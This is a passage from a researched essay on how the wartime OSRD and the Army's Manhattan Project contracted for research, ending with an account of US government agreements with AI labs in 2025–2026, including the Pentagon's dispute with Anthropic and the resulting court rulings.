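The Army would have wanted a say in an atomic weapon whoever paid for the physics, and the generals and Stimson already had one through the group that set policy on uranium. In September 1942 a Military Policy Committee took over general direction of the project, including production, strategy and tactics. Its three members were an Army general, a Navy admiral and Bush, who chaired it, with Conant as his alternate. Groves carried out its decisions. The Nuclear Museum reports that Bush hoped this arrangement would give scientists better access to decisions, so he does not seem to have regarded it as a surrender to the military.

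In practice, Groves's authority grew as the factories did. He set production schedules, made sure the bomb designers kept up with them, and eventually arranged for the use of the bombs. This is better evidence of what the transfer led to than of why it happened.

The Army may have needed the research contracts as well because research and development were hard to separate. Command and construction do not fully explain it, since radar researchers stayed with the OSRD even when they followed their devices into the factory. In a passage about what to share with Britain, the December report describes the line between research and development as "nebulous" and notes that the same people often did both. A new measurement in Chicago could change the design of a plant that the Army had already begun to build. Groves could manage such changes more easily if the scientists worked for him, and Gross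 and Sampat cite a historian who says Groves immediately turned the research groups into "an engineering and production effort".

The state of the science also contributed to the transfer. On December 2, 1942, Compton's group in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, in a pile that would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. By the spring of 1943 the OSRD had abandoned the centrifuge, and it soon abandoned heavy water too. Most of the open questions about the three remaining methods concerned engineering. By then, keeping the contracts at the OSRD would have protected less independent science.

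### The retroactive patent change

Bush and Roosevelt also changed who would own the results. Some early uranium contracts contained the long-form clause, which let the contractor keep its inventions and gave the government a license for defense. The Manhattan District (1946), in its history of project patents, records that Roosevelt directed in the summer of 1942 that patents be used to control the project as much as possible. The OSRD's lawyers therefore renegotiated the long-form contracts to the short form, under which the government decided who owned an invention. They made the change retroactive to the date each contract took effect, so it covered inventions the contractor had already made.

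The uranium project used patents to control a secret weapon, and it filed the applications under secrecy orders because a published patent explains how an invention works. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Atomic Patents* that Bush was the system's original champion. Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) describes it as an ad hoc attempt at legal control, in which the government secretly sought a monopoly on the patents for both nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

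During the war the government could use an invention without owning it, because patent owners could only sue for compensation. Ownership mattered for control after the war. The December report said that atomic power would clearly always have to be under close government control, because a power plant would also produce a probable explosive. The committee expected to exercise that control "by license or otherwise". A public radio report carried by WVIA (2008) mentions two other worries: that scientists who owned patents might try to control how others used their inventions, and that somebody abroad might patent an important idea first. In that report, Wellerstein described the policy as an attempt at "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry".

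The retroactive change required the contractors' consent, and the Manhattan District's history describes negotiations rather than orders, with little about why the contractors agreed. One likely reason is that their patents were already hard to exploit, because a contractor could not sell a secret invention to the public. Nobody had an atomic energy business to protect in 1942, either, whereas the radio firms that had fought the NDRC's first clause were defending existing markets. Some organizations went further and gave the government inventions they had made before signing any contract. The process was slow, and the patent staff were still renegotiating old contracts at the end of 1946.

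In its own contracts, the Army tried to separate atomic uses of inventions from all others. It normally took title to the inventions, but it promised some companies rights outside the project's field.

| Work under the Army contract | What the contractor could count on keeping |
|---|---|
| Standard goods, or equipment built to the Army's design | Its inventions, because the contract did not ask for them |
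| Production with some development | At least the sole license outside atomic energy, and the right to license others |
| Production with considerable development or research | At least a nonexclusive license outside atomic energy |
| Basic research | Nothing by right |

For example, a company that improved a pump for the diffusion plant might keep the right to sell it to oil refineries, while the government owned the patent and controlled its use in atomic work. This compromise was more careful than either OSRD clause because it gave the government control over the dangerous use and left the company much of the ordinary market.

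Firms still bargained over patent terms. General Electric asked to keep title to any invention that was not important to the project, and some of the Army's local engineers copied its clause into other contracts, thinking it was standard. General Electric later accepted the usual terms for most of its work on the project. The chemical company DuPont instead insisted that its largest contract give it no patent rights and no duty to report inventions. By the end of 1946 the patent staff were administering 2,424 contracts and subcontracts and had recorded some 5,600 inventions.

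After the project's contracts passed to the Army, Bush, as director of the OSRD, kept formal custody of all the government's patent rights from the project, on Roosevelt's instructions. These included rights from contracts that the Army had written, and he held them long after the OSRD had given up the research.

A new contract clause also could not cover inventions made before the project. Szilard fought the government for compensation for a patent application on chain reactions he had filed before the American program began. Turchetti's *Slow Neutrons* describes a similar dispute between the government and Enrico Fermi, the physicist who led the work on the Chicago pile. Fermi had a patent on a basic process for producing atomic energy, and they argued over royalties for its use during and after the war.

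### The Army's contractors

The Army also relied on contractors to run the laboratories and factories. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. Union Carbide operated the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The University of Chicago kept its laboratory. None of these contractors became a government department, and their managers and scientists did not have to join the Army.

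In November 1942 the Military Policy Committee asked a group of engineers to review the project from a manufacturing point of view. The engineers advised the committee to hire experienced organizations to run the plants and to give them "full responsibility and corresponding authority for progress of the work". Bush took a similar approach to the OSRD's laboratories.

The Army also kept the OSRD's practice of letting contractors start work before signing a formal contract. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* sets out the job in detail, but DuPont and the government signed it about nine months after work had begun under an informal letter of agreement. DuPont was building three plutonium reactors, a fuel factory and two huge chemical plants on much the same basis as Pauling, who had waited nearly seven months for a $4,250 contract.

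DuPont was extremely reluctant to take the job, and the government had to offer protection that no ordinary OSRD contractor needed. According to the December report, there was a very slight chance that the plutonium process might destroy all life over a large area. People might also claim years later that the work had harmed them, and such claims would be hard to disprove. The committee asked Roosevelt to let the War Department pay for everything and cover any loss, lawsuit or injury connected with the work. The government indemnified DuPont, the University of Chicago and their subcontractors (Department of Energy, 1985).

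The most important change was who owned the equipment. Under the OSRD, universities and radio companies had often worked in their own buildings and laboratories. The Army bought the land and paid for the new plants, and the government owned them, along with the town at Oak Ridge. The government therefore depended on these companies for their people, not their property. If DuPont had left Hanford, it would have taken its engineers and its experience, but the reactors would have stayed.

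The Army also tightened secrecy, although it had inherited the principle from the OSRD. According to the Manhattan District, both organizations divided technical information so that each group saw only what it needed. For the most sensitive inventions, only the head of a local patent group and one chosen assistant could prepare the patent application. Consultants had to promise their inventions to the government before anyone told them about the project, and their employers had to agree in writing.

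Groves's command was the other break with the OSRD. Bush had let contractors choose their methods and had used renewals to steer them. Groves had one objective and a schedule, and he coordinated the contractors so that each part of the project was ready when the next one needed it. Yet he worked through the leaders of the civilian laboratories and kept Conant and Tolman as his scientific advisers. The Army got its control by owning the factories, the materials and the patents, while the companies still belonged to their shareholders. The bomb is therefore weak evidence that a government must take over companies to control a decisive technology, though other reasons might prompt it to take over AI companies.

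### What Congress made public

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1, 1946 turned much of this wartime arrangement into permanent law. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan District's activities at the end of the year. The commission came to own all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium and uranium enriched for use in bombs or reactors, and the plants that could make it in significant quantities. Companies could no longer own either, even if they had paid for them, though Congress promised to compensate anyone who lost material.

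Congress also went beyond Roosevelt's patent policy. He had tried to bring the atomic patents under government control, whereas section 11 of the act, reprinted in NSA's *New Laws*, banned patents on inventions that were useful only for producing fissionable material or for using it in a weapon. The act revoked existing patents of this kind and promised their owners "just compensation". If an invention also had other uses, its owner could keep the patent but could not enforce it against anyone making fissionable material or atomic weapons.

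These rules applied to everyone, including inventors who had never signed a government contract. But the act did not nationalize the contractors. The University of California continued to run Los Alamos. The title page of the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History, Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* lists the Atomic Energy Commission and contract W-7405-ENG-36, which still has the Army engineers' abbreviation, "ENG", in its number.

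## How well did the contract system work?

The Army took over the uranium work, but the OSRD's other large programs stayed under civilian contract until the end of the war, so they are a better test of its methods. Judging them means asking whether the research produced useful weapons and medicines in time, whether the contracts were the reason, and how the spending affected American research afterward. These questions need separate answers because a rich agency with able scientists might succeed under any kind of agreement, and a city might benefit for decades from a laboratory whose inventions came too late for the war.

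### Weapons and medicines in time for the war

The proximity fuze was one of the clearest successes. Antiaircraft gunners had needed either a direct hit or a timer set to burst the shell where they expected the plane to be. The radio fuze removed the need for either, and gunners used it against German aircraft and V-1 flying bombs. Gross and Sampat rank it among the OSRD's most important contributions to the fighting. Johns Hopkins University's new Applied Physics Laboratory led the program, for which the OSRD authorized $26.4 million, about 5 percent of the agency's total spending.

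The armed services bought more than $3 billion worth of radar by 1945, and $300 million worth of equipment to jam enemy radar. The Radiation Laboratory supported work on over 100 different systems. The purchases are better evidence of the laboratory's value than the praise of its own university, MIT, which in 1946 credited the radar project with advancing its field by 25 years in five. Radar barely featured in American strategy at the start of the war, but officers came to want it in huge quantities. However, the $3 billion probably includes sets that owed little to the OSRD, because the Naval Research Laboratory and the Army Signal Corps had worked on radar before the NDRC existed.

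The medical results were more mixed. Gross and Sampat write that by 1943 there was enough penicillin for American and Allied troops and for civilians, but their production figures suggest that this wasn't true until 1944. Treating one patient took about a million units, so the 425 million units that firms made in December 1943 would have treated only about 425 people. The output of June 1944 would have treated more than 100,000. The OSRD's main contribution was to organize the clinical trials. A National Research Council committee gave hospitals free penicillin in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered over 10,000 patients. The expansion of production was mostly the work of the War Production Board and the companies.

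Chloroquine came too late to help during the war, so the useful result of wartime malaria research concerned an old drug, atabrine. Generals had hesitated to force soldiers to take it, but after the safety findings of 1943, General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to use it.

The synthetic penicillin program failed outright, although some chemists had promised results within months. Gross and Sampat attribute this to unexpected scientific difficulties, poor exchange of information with the British, and a shortage of penicillin for experiments. The program may even have delayed production of natural penicillin, because companies had less reason to build fermentation plants that a successful synthesis would make obsolete.

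Some failures came from backing rival methods, most of which were bound to lose. Bush required first that a project help win the current war, and he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry because he thought such rockets would matter only in later wars. By that standard the fuze and radar succeeded and chloroquine did not, even though it saved many lives after the war.

### Did the contracts make the difference?

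Nobody ran the same research through government laboratories, so there is no direct comparison. The OSRD also had a lot of existing knowledge to build on. Scientists understood the basic physics of radar before the war, a British team had invented the magnetron, and an Oxford laboratory had already purified penicillin. The New Atlantis (2020) argues that the war's best-known technologies show how long and unpredictable the path from discovery to invention can be. Conant likewise thought that basic research should be done before a crisis. An agency with the same contracts in 1917 would have had much less knowledge to build on.

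*The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens 1994) compares the OSRD with the War Industries Board, which coordinated American industry during the First World War. Both relied on leading figures from private institutions and tried to keep politicians and officials from interfering. Owens attributes the OSRD's better record only partly to its power to sign contracts, which the board lacked; it could do little more than advise. The OSRD also organized a year and a half before the United States entered the war, while the board got going only months after American entry into a much shorter war. By 1940 the government had more administrative capacity, and the country had more research laboratories.

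The OSRD's medical programs offer another partial comparison. The leading makers of natural penicillin and many of the firms working on malaria did so without OSRD contracts, while the synthetic penicillin program used them and failed. Synthesis was a much harder problem, so its failure is not evidence against contracts. But the comparison does show that companies with a commercial interest could sometimes get a wartime job done without these contracts when they had coordination, scarce equipment and a large customer.

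Gross and Sampat point to other advantages that had little to do with the form of agreement. Bush had direct access to Roosevelt, the agency had an almost unlimited budget, and its senior leaders already trusted one another. As a new organization, it had few established procedures to slow it down. A chain of government laboratories would have benefited from all of these, but it could not have started at once in places where scientists were already working. Of the advantages credited to contracts, this one has the clearest evidence.

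### Where the money went

Gross and Sampat's figures show how unevenly the OSRD distributed its research money.

| Contractor | Contract total | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | $106.8 million | 23.1% |
| Caltech | $76.6 million | 16.6% |
| Harvard | $29.1 million | 6.3% |
| Ten largest university contractors | $284.0 million | 61.5% |
| Western Electric (the largest company contractor) | $15.2 million | 3.3% |
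| Ten largest company contractors | $57.8 million | 12.5% |

The OSRD had 461 contractors, so more than 440 shared the remaining 26 percent. Senator Kilgore worried about both big business and elite universities, but the universities dominated the research money. MIT alone received nearly twice as much as the ten largest companies together. But companies did better from production, and these totals exclude Army and Navy orders for finished equipment.

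The three universities at the top of the table employed Compton, Tolman and Conant, and together received 46 percent of the money. Western Electric was AT&T's manufacturing arm, and Jewett, another committee member, was an AT&T vice president. Compton was absent from the formal decision on the radar laboratory, but this was a limited safeguard because the people deciding were his close colleagues. Boston was not a center of the electronics industry in 1940, and Gross and Sampat think the NDRC's ties to MIT may have influenced the decision.

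The usual defense of this concentration is urgency, and the nature of the work partly supports it. The parts of a radar system have to work together, so dividing the research among many universities would have made it harder. Medical research was easier to divide, and the CMR spread its money more widely. New York received the largest share of the CMR's spending, 22 percent, while Massachusetts received a third of the NDRC's. Even so, ten states received 89 percent of the CMR's money.

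Urgency explains why the NDRC wanted one large radar laboratory, but it is a weaker explanation for putting the laboratory at MIT, since most of the staff had to come from elsewhere. Gross and Sampat concede that nobody can know whether relying on elite institutions was the most efficient method, though they find it "hard to argue with the results". Those results show that the chosen institutions were capable, but not what the scientists and small firms left out of the program would have done with the same money.

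Urgency is a weaker defense of some of the medical research. The CMR's contractors sometimes tested treatments on prisoners and people living in institutions, many of whom could not freely refuse the risks. Modern rules would not allow this.

### Rivalry with the Navy

The Naval Research Laboratory had some reason to see the NDRC as a competitor, since it already had its own radar work. Bush prevailed with the help of other Navy offices, but the competition for people continued throughout the war. Admiral Julius Furer, who coordinated the Navy's wartime research, later wrote that very few people in the armed services had any idea of the weapons that science might offer. Owens thinks Furer was exaggerating, "but only slightly".

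Despite this rivalry, the NDRC worked with the Naval Research Laboratory and the Army Signal Corps on radar jamming after Pearl Harbor. The OSRD's own divisions also fought over shared projects such as aiming guns by radar. They settled one dispute by setting up a joint venture, and Bush settled another by decree. It is hard to say how much time these quarrels took up, because few people had a reason to record it.

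### Histories by the participants

Much of the favorable evidence comes from people who had worked for the OSRD. Baxter wrote the agency's official history, which won the Pulitzer Prize in 1947, and Stewart's book belonged to a series the agency supervised. These books appeared while Congress was debating how the government should fund science in peacetime, and a success story would help persuade Congress that scientists could manage public money themselves.

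Bush began influencing this debate before the war ended. In November 1944 Roosevelt sent him a public letter asking what lessons the OSRD offered for peacetime. Bush and other presidential advisers had drafted the letter, partly to counter Kilgore's proposals. Bush replied with his report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*.

Owens recommends the contract files that Stewart's office kept, which are often humdrum but less influenced by the opinions of wartime leaders and later historians. Contract totals and patent records have a similar advantage, although they measure how much work people did rather than how useful it was.

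### Patents and jobs after the war

*America, Jump-Started*, by Gross and Sampat, uses patent records to examine whether the OSRD's spending had lasting effects on American invention. The study divides the country into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. It measures each cluster's exposure to the war effort by its "OSRD rate", the share of its patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded research. In communications, the rate was 45.5 percent in Middlesex County and 6.8 percent in Essex County, New Jersey.

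Gross and Sampat compare patenting in more and less exposed clusters from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, their main equation is:

ln(patents in a cluster in year t) = βₜ × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect accounts for permanent differences between clusters, such as Middlesex County's larger number of inventors, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes. The coefficient βₜ shows how strongly wartime exposure was related to patenting in a given year, compared with the period before the war. This version covers only clusters with at least one OSRD patent. Another version sorts these clusters into four groups by exposure and compares each group with clusters that had no OSRD patents.

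Before the war, patenting followed similar trends in the more and less exposed clusters. After the war, a cluster with twice the OSRD rate of another had about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to their prewar levels. By 1970 the most exposed clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those with no OSRD patents. The American Economic Association, which published the study, gives the example of Route 128, the highway outside Boston where the first American high-technology cluster formed.

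This growth came mainly from companies that were not OSRD contractors and from patents that did not cite OSRD inventions. Continued military spending does not seem to explain it, because the effect was similar in clusters with high and low levels of government-funded patenting after the war. Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work started a process of agglomeration, in which companies and skilled people move to places that already have many of both.

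According to the 2022 version of the study, electrical and electronics industries had roughly 90 percent more employees in 1980 in counties where they had OSRD patents than elsewhere, after allowing for general differences between counties. More new companies had also started in the counties with those patents, especially from the 1940s on.

The employment result is less certain than the patent result. Gross and Sampat had no comparable employment figures from before the war, so they could not check whether these industries were already growing faster in the same places. They could check this for new companies, and they found a small difference as early as the 1930s. Their list of companies dates from 1980, so it omits any that had closed by then.

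The patent comparison has limits too. The OSRD chose its contractors for their ability, not at random, so the similar prewar trends are important evidence but not proof that the places would have stayed alike. The clusters also affected one another. If an electronics company moved to Boston from a county with no OSRD work, the gap in patenting between the two places would widen without any increase in the national total. Patenting did decline after the war in the less exposed clusters. To look for a national effect, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones. American patenting grew more in the technologies that the OSRD had funded most heavily, which suggests that the funding did more than move inventors from place to place.

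The benefits were also narrow. They came entirely from counties that had been in the top 5 percent for patenting in the 1930s, and most were in electrical and electronic technology. Gross and Sampat therefore think Kilgore was right to worry about lasting concentration. Their results are good evidence that a large burst of applied research can help places that already have many inventors. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of using contracts, because a government laboratory in Cambridge with the same scientists and budget might have attracted the same companies.

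### What Bush wanted to leave behind

Bush did not want peacetime science to work like the OSRD. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* he urged the country to "proceed with caution in carrying over the methods which work in wartime". He feared that assigning problems to scientists would lead to government micromanagement in peacetime, so he wanted a single agency to fund basic research. Around the same time he called the OSRD's administration a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings", but did not say which undertakings he meant.

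Most of the research that Bush's own agency funded was applied, which fits poorly with his argument that curiosity-driven research leads to technology. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz has called that claim a "bald-faced but beautiful lie", and wants the government to steer science toward practical ends. The New Atlantis, which published Sarewitz's criticism, replies that technology also needs undirected research. The wartime record partly supports both views, since the OSRD steered its contractors closely but relied on discoveries from undirected research.

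Bush did not get the single agency he wanted. Congress argued over the plan for five years, and President Truman insisted on appointing the director. By the time the National Science Foundation opened, the Office of Naval Research, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over many of the OSRD's remaining contracts. The foundation's budget was small, and agencies with practical missions, especially the military, dominated federal research.

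Owens blames the contract system itself for this disappointment, arguing that the approach that let Bush mobilize quickly also encouraged public-private arrangements to multiply without control, and that civilian oversight failed. "Counterproductive" in Owens's title refers to this damage to Bush's postwar hopes, not to a failure to produce weapons. The argument is plausible because any agency with a research budget could copy the OSRD's contracts. But the Cold War would probably have greatly increased military research under any system, and the long delay in Congress gave the other agencies time to establish themselves.

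After the war, the National Institutes of Health largely returned to funding medical research through grants rather than contracts, and the National Science Foundation came to prefer grants too. Officials of the Public Health Service had fought Bush for control of medical research during the war and had always preferred grants, which let researchers choose their own problems and change direction.

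## What agreements does Washington have with AI labs now?

The Defense Department and the Department of Energy have the best-known agreements with AI labs today. Both have roots in the wartime system. The Defense Department has also used its old name, the War Department, since 2025, and the Energy Department inherited the laboratories of the Atomic Energy Commission. As of December 2026, neither has an agreement much like an OSRD contract, which paid for research on problems that Bush and his committees had chosen. The Defense Department mostly pays for access to models that companies have already built for the commercial market, and the Energy Department accepts donated computing time and model access from companies.

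### The defense awards of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, for military, intelligence and office work. The CDAO called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it preferred to adapt products already on sale. It was also giving military commands and the Joint Staff access to many of the latest general-purpose models through an Army platform.

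The CDAO called the agreements "contract awards" and said it had used its own acquisition authority, but it did not name their legal form. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes two-year contracts for prototypes. This suggests but does not prove that they are other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules and which the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. The two sides can negotiate most of the terms of such an agreement, as the NDRC and its contractors did.

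These awards resemble an OSRD contract more closely than the Pentagon's other known agreements with the labs do. The Pentagon supplies a problem, and the company's engineers help to solve it. But the company has already done the most expensive research, training the model, at its own expense and with other customers in mind. Pauling, by contrast, developed his oxygen meter after the NDRC described the Navy's problem to him.

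The Pentagon has not published a full list of how it uses the models. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, national security agencies use its model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

### Classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements to put companies' AI products on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the morning's press release listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia and Reflection, and that Oracle joined later that day. The department describes all eight as frontier AI companies, but the group is mixed. SpaceX now owns xAI, while Nvidia mainly sells chips, Oracle mainly sells software and cloud computing, and Reflection is a startup that Nvidia backs.

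The companies agreed to provide resources to run their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's grades for networks that hold secret and even more sensitive information. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) notes that officials did not disclose the contracts' value, the timing or which models would be deployed first. OpenAI and SpaceX already had products in military use, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that the new terms extended that use to everyday operations.

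These agreements aim to give the department large-scale access to AI. More than 1.3 million people in the department had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the platform's first five months. The department also said it wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. The OSRD backed rival contractors because nobody knew which approach would work, whereas the Pentagon can already try the finished products. It wants several suppliers partly so that it can replace one, and by May it had recently fallen out with Anthropic, which was not on the list.

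### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department leads it, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* said in July 2026 that more than 15 federal agencies would take part. The government has drawn up 33 scientific challenges, and one of the new ones is to speed up the design of weapons components with AI agents, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*. The Pentagon expects to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after.

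This side of the program resembles the OSRD in that the government chooses the problems and pays teams to work on them. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that the first 278 team awards included more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits. Large teams needed a private partner to apply.

The frontier labs appear mainly as donors. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* described the early agreements as research partnerships. By July 22 the department counted more than $800 million in commitments from its partners, including computing credits, access to models, scientific expertise and some direct funding.

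On October 8 the White House announced a further $2.4 billion in pledges from eleven companies. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* gives the breakdown from the White House fact sheet. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1 billion and $500 million, respectively. OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, so these three labs account for only about a fifth of the total.

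The headline figure is not comparable to a research budget. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the companies promised credits and software tools rather than cash, and that the fact sheet does not explain how these were valued or over what period the companies would deliver them. If a company values its credits at the price it charges customers, providing them may cost it much less than the stated value. It is also unclear whether the October total includes some of the July commitments.

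In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), an executive at the consulting firm Thoughtworks said that companies were investing now because they expected revenue to follow. OSRD contractors had similar hopes, but Bush covered their costs. The makers of natural penicillin are a closer parallel because they paid for their own research.

### Anthropic's two limits

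Anthropic says that in June 2024 it became the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks. It attached conditions to the use of the model, Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes what the company later told the court. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, and that September it insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

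The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* records the company's reason for each limit. Anthropic said that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians, an objection that better models could remove. It also said that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, which would remain an objection however good the models became.

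The government objected to the restrictions on practical grounds and on principle. The Justice Department argued that the limits left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (Reuters, via Newsmax, 2026). The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said authority over the military belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could rule out uses that the law might allow, but neither proposed that the military break the law.

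In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to the appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth's ultimatum had raised the prospect of using the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president give defense orders priority over other business (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

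The government declared Claude too dangerous to use, whereas an order under the DPA would have treated it as something the military needed. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government had never publicly applied this label to an American company. Congress had written the laws behind it to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration.

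Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department also canceled its contracts with the company, according to a court order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprinted.

Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, the lost contracts would have provided less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $14 billion a year in February and more than $47 billion in May. The bigger danger was losing customers who also worked for the Pentagon, and some defense contractors stopped using Claude. Anthropic has estimated its losses in the billions of dollars. But the publicity helped make Claude the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and in November the company raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on Nasdaq,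 according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

The firms that refused the NDRC's first patent clause got better terms, but they had not asked for a say in how the armed forces used their inventions. The Pentagon also had other labs to turn to in 2026, whereas the NDRC wanted the know-how of particular companies. Even so, the military could not drop Claude at once. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

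### Export controls in June

On June 9 Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 for a small group of organizations that defend computer systems and Fable 5 for the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department reportedly ordered Anthropic to keep both away from foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic then shut off both models for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and the models became available again.

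This may have had little to do with the argument over military use. Anthropic had already limited access to an earlier Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had called that model "a separate national security moment". One order took two commercial products off the market for 18 days, although the government had neither bought them nor taken control of the company. The closest wartime equivalent is the Patent Office's secrecy order.

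### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order to the agencies. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was, for the time being, excluded from defense contracts but still able to work with other agencies. The final rulings left a similar division.

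| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Effect | Military contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |

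Lin permanently blocked the first designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim". Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, in violation of its right to free speech, and had denied it due process. She also held that the statute covered sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company's open enforcement of its contract terms.

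The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader law, which also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" how a product works. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated its product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's good motives made no difference. He rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

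The majority's practical concern has some merit. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the court noted that Claude had already refused requests from government users, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage". A trained refusal stays in the model after delivery, and a buyer cannot easily predict when it will take effect.

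But the Pentagon could have protected itself from an unreliable product by canceling its own contracts. The designation also controls what other companies use when they work for the military. The majority's definition could cover every frontier lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

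Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13. It argued that under the ruling, a law about hostile foreign actors could apply to any government contractor. It also argued that the ruling ignored evidence of retaliation and conflicted with the circuit's own precedents on due process, and that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond. On November 18, the administration asked the full court to deny the petition, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the petition as still open that month.

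The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. On November 20 Michael told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, much broader restrictions than the two limits Anthropic describes. He may have been describing its terms from before the negotiations. He added that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

### Voluntary commitments

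While fighting Anthropic in court, the administration also asked AI labs, including Anthropic, for voluntary help with safety. A June 2 executive order called for a framework under which government and industry would evaluate frontier models together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). The government had not published the framework by September 9, when advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected to a confidential process that would give the government priority access to models.

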